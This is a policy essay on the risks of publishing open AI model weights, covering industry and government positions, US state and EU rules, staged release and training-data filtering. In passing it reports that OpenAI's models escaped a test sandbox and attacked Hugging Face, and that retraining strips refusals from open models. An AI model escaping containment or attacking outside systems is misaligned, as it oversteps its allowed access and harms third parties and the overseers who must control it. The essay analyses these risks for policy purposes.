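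Michael Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, rejects this whole way of thinking. His *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that people are stopped from making biological weapons by the need for laboratory skills, equipment and materials, not by a lack of written information. It adds that companies that make DNA to order can screen orders. Frank wants Congress to strengthen those barriers directly.

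Better screening is a good idea whatever happens to open models, and Greenblatt wants it too. He thinks it could remove most of the risk from the first models that cross his threshold. But his estimate is for a world where screening has not yet been strengthened, and Frank doesn't estimate how much the existing barriers reduce the danger. Frank also writes that closed models can provide much of the same text, though that is less true when their filters work, as they partly did against the bird flu researcher whom Anthropic caught.

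### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

The letter in which Microsoft and others defended distillation was mainly an attempt to head off restrictions on open models. It was triggered by the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories, and PPC Land counted 77 three days later. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

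The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and altered copies are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models are not automatically safe, since outsiders can breach or misuse them. They ask the government to give startups more computing power, invest in shared training data and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions".

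Events at OpenAI and Anthropic that month support the point about closed models. But the signatories do not claim that breaches cause more misuse than open releases, and they give no figures for either. Their letter also weakens Frank's claim that nearly the whole industry outside Anthropic does not believe in the supposed risks, because it calls those risks real and several of the companies he names as supporters had signed it.

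Amodei replied in a July 27 post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, so whether other models have open weights is irrelevant to this threat. He also worries about hacking and biological attacks, and thinks open models may pose a higher risk of these than closed ones.

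He proposed three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should pass through mandatory safety tests before release.

Only the third deals directly with the decision to publish weights. The other two would slow the Chinese companies that now make the best open models, so they might reduce misuse indirectly by delaying new releases.

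Amodei also disputed the idea that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defense would take years. This is a good reason to doubt that what happened in software security will happen in every field. But the signatories had written only that safety "may depend" on giving more people the ability to test models, which is a more cautious claim than the one he disputed.

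Amodei's post leaves out what should happen to an open model that fails the tests. If its developer isn't allowed to publish it, mandatory testing amounts to a ban on publishing that model. Alexander noticed the same gap. Amodei endorsed open models without dangerous abilities, but the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 about a month after Amodei's post.

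The reply drew several criticisms. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licenses. Kahn (2026) answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Others thought Anthropic was poorly placed to object to distillation, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Mishcon de Reya considered the worries about hacking credible but warned that restricted access could favor large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. The firm favored regulating models by capability and risk, not by openness alone, which is close to testing both open- and closed-weight models.

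Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database software Redis, came closest to the breach reading. Writing as antirez, he argued that "the real risk is leaks, not releases", because one person with access and bad intentions could leak a closed model that its developer never meant to publish, while open models come out after testing and after similar models have been available through hosted services for a while.

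Sanfilippo predicts where the first serious disaster will come from, but does not say that leaks have caused most misuse so far. He writes that a leak would put the world "back in the situation of open models". If that situation is dangerous after a leak, it is also dangerous after the official release of an equally capable model. The difference is timing, since a leak might give defenders no warning, while a release usually comes months after a comparable closed model. His argument is therefore a good reason to guard weights better and release them later, but not to stop worrying about releases.

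Brooks, Sanfilippo and Amodei agree on more than their quarrel suggests. Brooks would accept a rule that developers of the most capable models get outside tests before release, share the results with a government institute and explain their decision. Sanfilippo wants an international safety body because he thinks no company should judge its own model alone. Amodei says testing would have to be global and include China. But more testing also carries a risk, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. A law that requires such tests should also require testers to contain the models.

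### What Washington has done

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of powerful models. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may let the government examine them for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* reports that Trump changed his mind about a stronger version after calls from Sacks and others in the technology industry. The government's testers at CAISI already had voluntary agreements with major developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

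Ten days after the order, the same administration forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline with an export-control letter. Officials who could not require a test could still shut off access to the models worldwide, but only because Anthropic ran the models itself.

The administration has also looked for ways to limit Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes options that officials were considering in July, including regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. In 2025 the Commerce Department had examined a stronger step, putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would cut Americans off from the labs' technology unless they had a license. Uko (2026) explains in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a full ban on models that anyone can download would be nearly impossible to enforce. Zhou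 (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

In November officials were considering a milder plan that would require American companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

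These measures might reduce American dependence on Chinese technology, but they would do very little about misuse because, as Amodei pointed out, the people who misuse models are seldom legitimate American businesses. A strict ban would also have hurt defenders. Hugging Face, which is based in New York, would have needed an alternative to GLM-5.2 to analyze the July attack.

### What the laws cover

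California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which must describe how they protect unreleased weights. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

Two limits in California's AI law exempted OpenAI from reporting the July attack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Under the first limit, a company whose weights were stolen could also stay silent if nobody was known to be hurt.

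OpenAI disclosed its role within days, so this gap did not hide the attack, but because of it nobody can say how many other escapes have gone unreported. Even when developers must report, they report to the state, not the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that it was strong but his work on it was not finished.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller company could publish a powerful model without being covered. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in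 2028. Audits could catch weak security that a company has no duty to report, such as a poorly isolated test environment.

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to covering theft, escapes and open release together. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must protect the weights of their most capable models until they publish or delete them, though a model weaker than one already available for download is exempt. That exemption is reasonable because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one they could download. Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks and copied weights, within five days. The July attack looks like such a breach, although OpenAI never planned to offer the main model involved to customers in Europe or anywhere else.

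The code lets developers publish weights, but those with the most capable models must first evaluate them and run adversarial tests. It also encourages open developers to focus on safeguards before release, since they can't monitor use afterward. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. Concordia AI and Z.AI say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and does harm with it.

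| Measure | Theft of weights | Containment failure | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary reviews | No reporting duty | No reporting duty | Optional government access before release |
| California | Published protections; report if someone is hurt or harm is catastrophic | Same reporting limit; tests like OpenAI's excluded | Allowed, with a published safety framework |
| New York, from 2027 | Report in 72 hours if it is a critical safety incident | Same | Published safety framework for the largest companies |
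| Illinois, from 2027 | Audits from 2028 may find weak security | Audits may find weak test environments | Audits of large developers |
| EU code of practice | Security duties; report in five days | Report serious breaches in five days | Allowed after evaluation and adversarial testing |
| Proposed US limits on Chinese models | Nothing | Nothing | Less use by American businesses |

### Between a hosted service and a download

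Developers can widen access to a model in stages before deciding whether to publish its weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a process in which a small group of defenders first uses the model through a hosted service and fixes the problems it finds. The public then gets monitored access, and the developer publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it. At an intermediate stage, customers can retrain the model on the developer's servers. This gives them much of the benefit of open weights, and the developer can still cut off anyone who trains the model to cause harm.

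Nobody seems to have measured whether staged release reduces misuse. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps over nine months in 2019 and saw little abuse, but GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much damage on any schedule. Z.AI's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was too short to be a fair test. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence should be required to move a model from one stage to the next.

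A hosted stage will also miss some of the misusers who matter most. Offenders who make images of child sexual abuse avoid hosted models because they fear the logs, so months of clean logs would be weak evidence of what they would do with downloaded weights. Staged release makes the most sense for hacking, because defenders can use the time to repair software even if no attacker uses the hosted model.

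The evidence for vetted access is better, at least for defense. Glasswing's partners used it to find thousands of flaws. Thinking Machines also cites the winners of a US government AI security contest, who retrained a model to find and fix flaws. But each approved user is another possible source of a leak. Unauthorized users got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, and the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers. Giving approved users a hosted model is safer than giving them the weights, because a developer can cut off unauthorized access by closing an account but can't recall leaked copies.

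Some researchers need the weights themselves. Most of what they learned about how easily a model's refusals can be removed came from examining and altering open models. A developer could let them work with the weights on its own machines, or publish the weights of a less capable model for them to study.

Before releasing the weights of its Inkling model, Thinking Machines ran internal tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and then retrained the model to comply with harmful requests. The retraining test matters most for an open release because it shows what the model can do after an attacker has removed its refusals. The retrained versions gave no more help with hacking or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than existing open models did, so the company published the weights.

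That result is reassuring about Inkling, which was not among the most capable models. It also compares Inkling only with models already in circulation, so small risks could still add up. Tests can also miss abilities. Japanese testers found that three wrong settings had hidden most of GLM-5.3's skill. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore recommend a lower danger threshold for abilities in open models than in closed ones. They would suspend a release that crosses one of their red lines.

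Z.AI has not always been so strict in practice. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release, with the weights published only after the safety evaluations were complete, but Anthropic and Irregular later found the model's safeguards weak. Completing evaluations before release protects the public only if the developer delays or cancels the release when the results are bad.

Filtering the training data is the one option that keeps working after people download the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested it by removing material related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, far more than earlier defenses had, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Removing knowledge from a finished model is much less reliable. Concordia AI and Z.AI report that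 retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone the effects of some of the best methods.

Those filtered models were much smaller than GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters. A larger model might work out some of what its developer removed. Greenblatt guesses that filtering virology data would cut the risk from open models to a half or a third of its current level. By his figures, that would still leave more than 30,000 expected deaths a year from models that cross his threshold. Amodei points to research on training dangerous knowledge into separate parts of a model, which the developer could leave out when it publishes the rest. This technique has worked only at small scale so far.

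Each option suits some harms better than others. A developer worried about biological weapons can filter the training data and test whether a skilled attacker can restore the missing knowledge. Filtering is less promising against hacking, where a developer would do better to give defenders early access and delay the release until they have installed fixes. Developers of image models could leave sexual material out of the training data, so that offenders would have to teach the model more themselves. This would not affect the image models that offenders have already downloaded.
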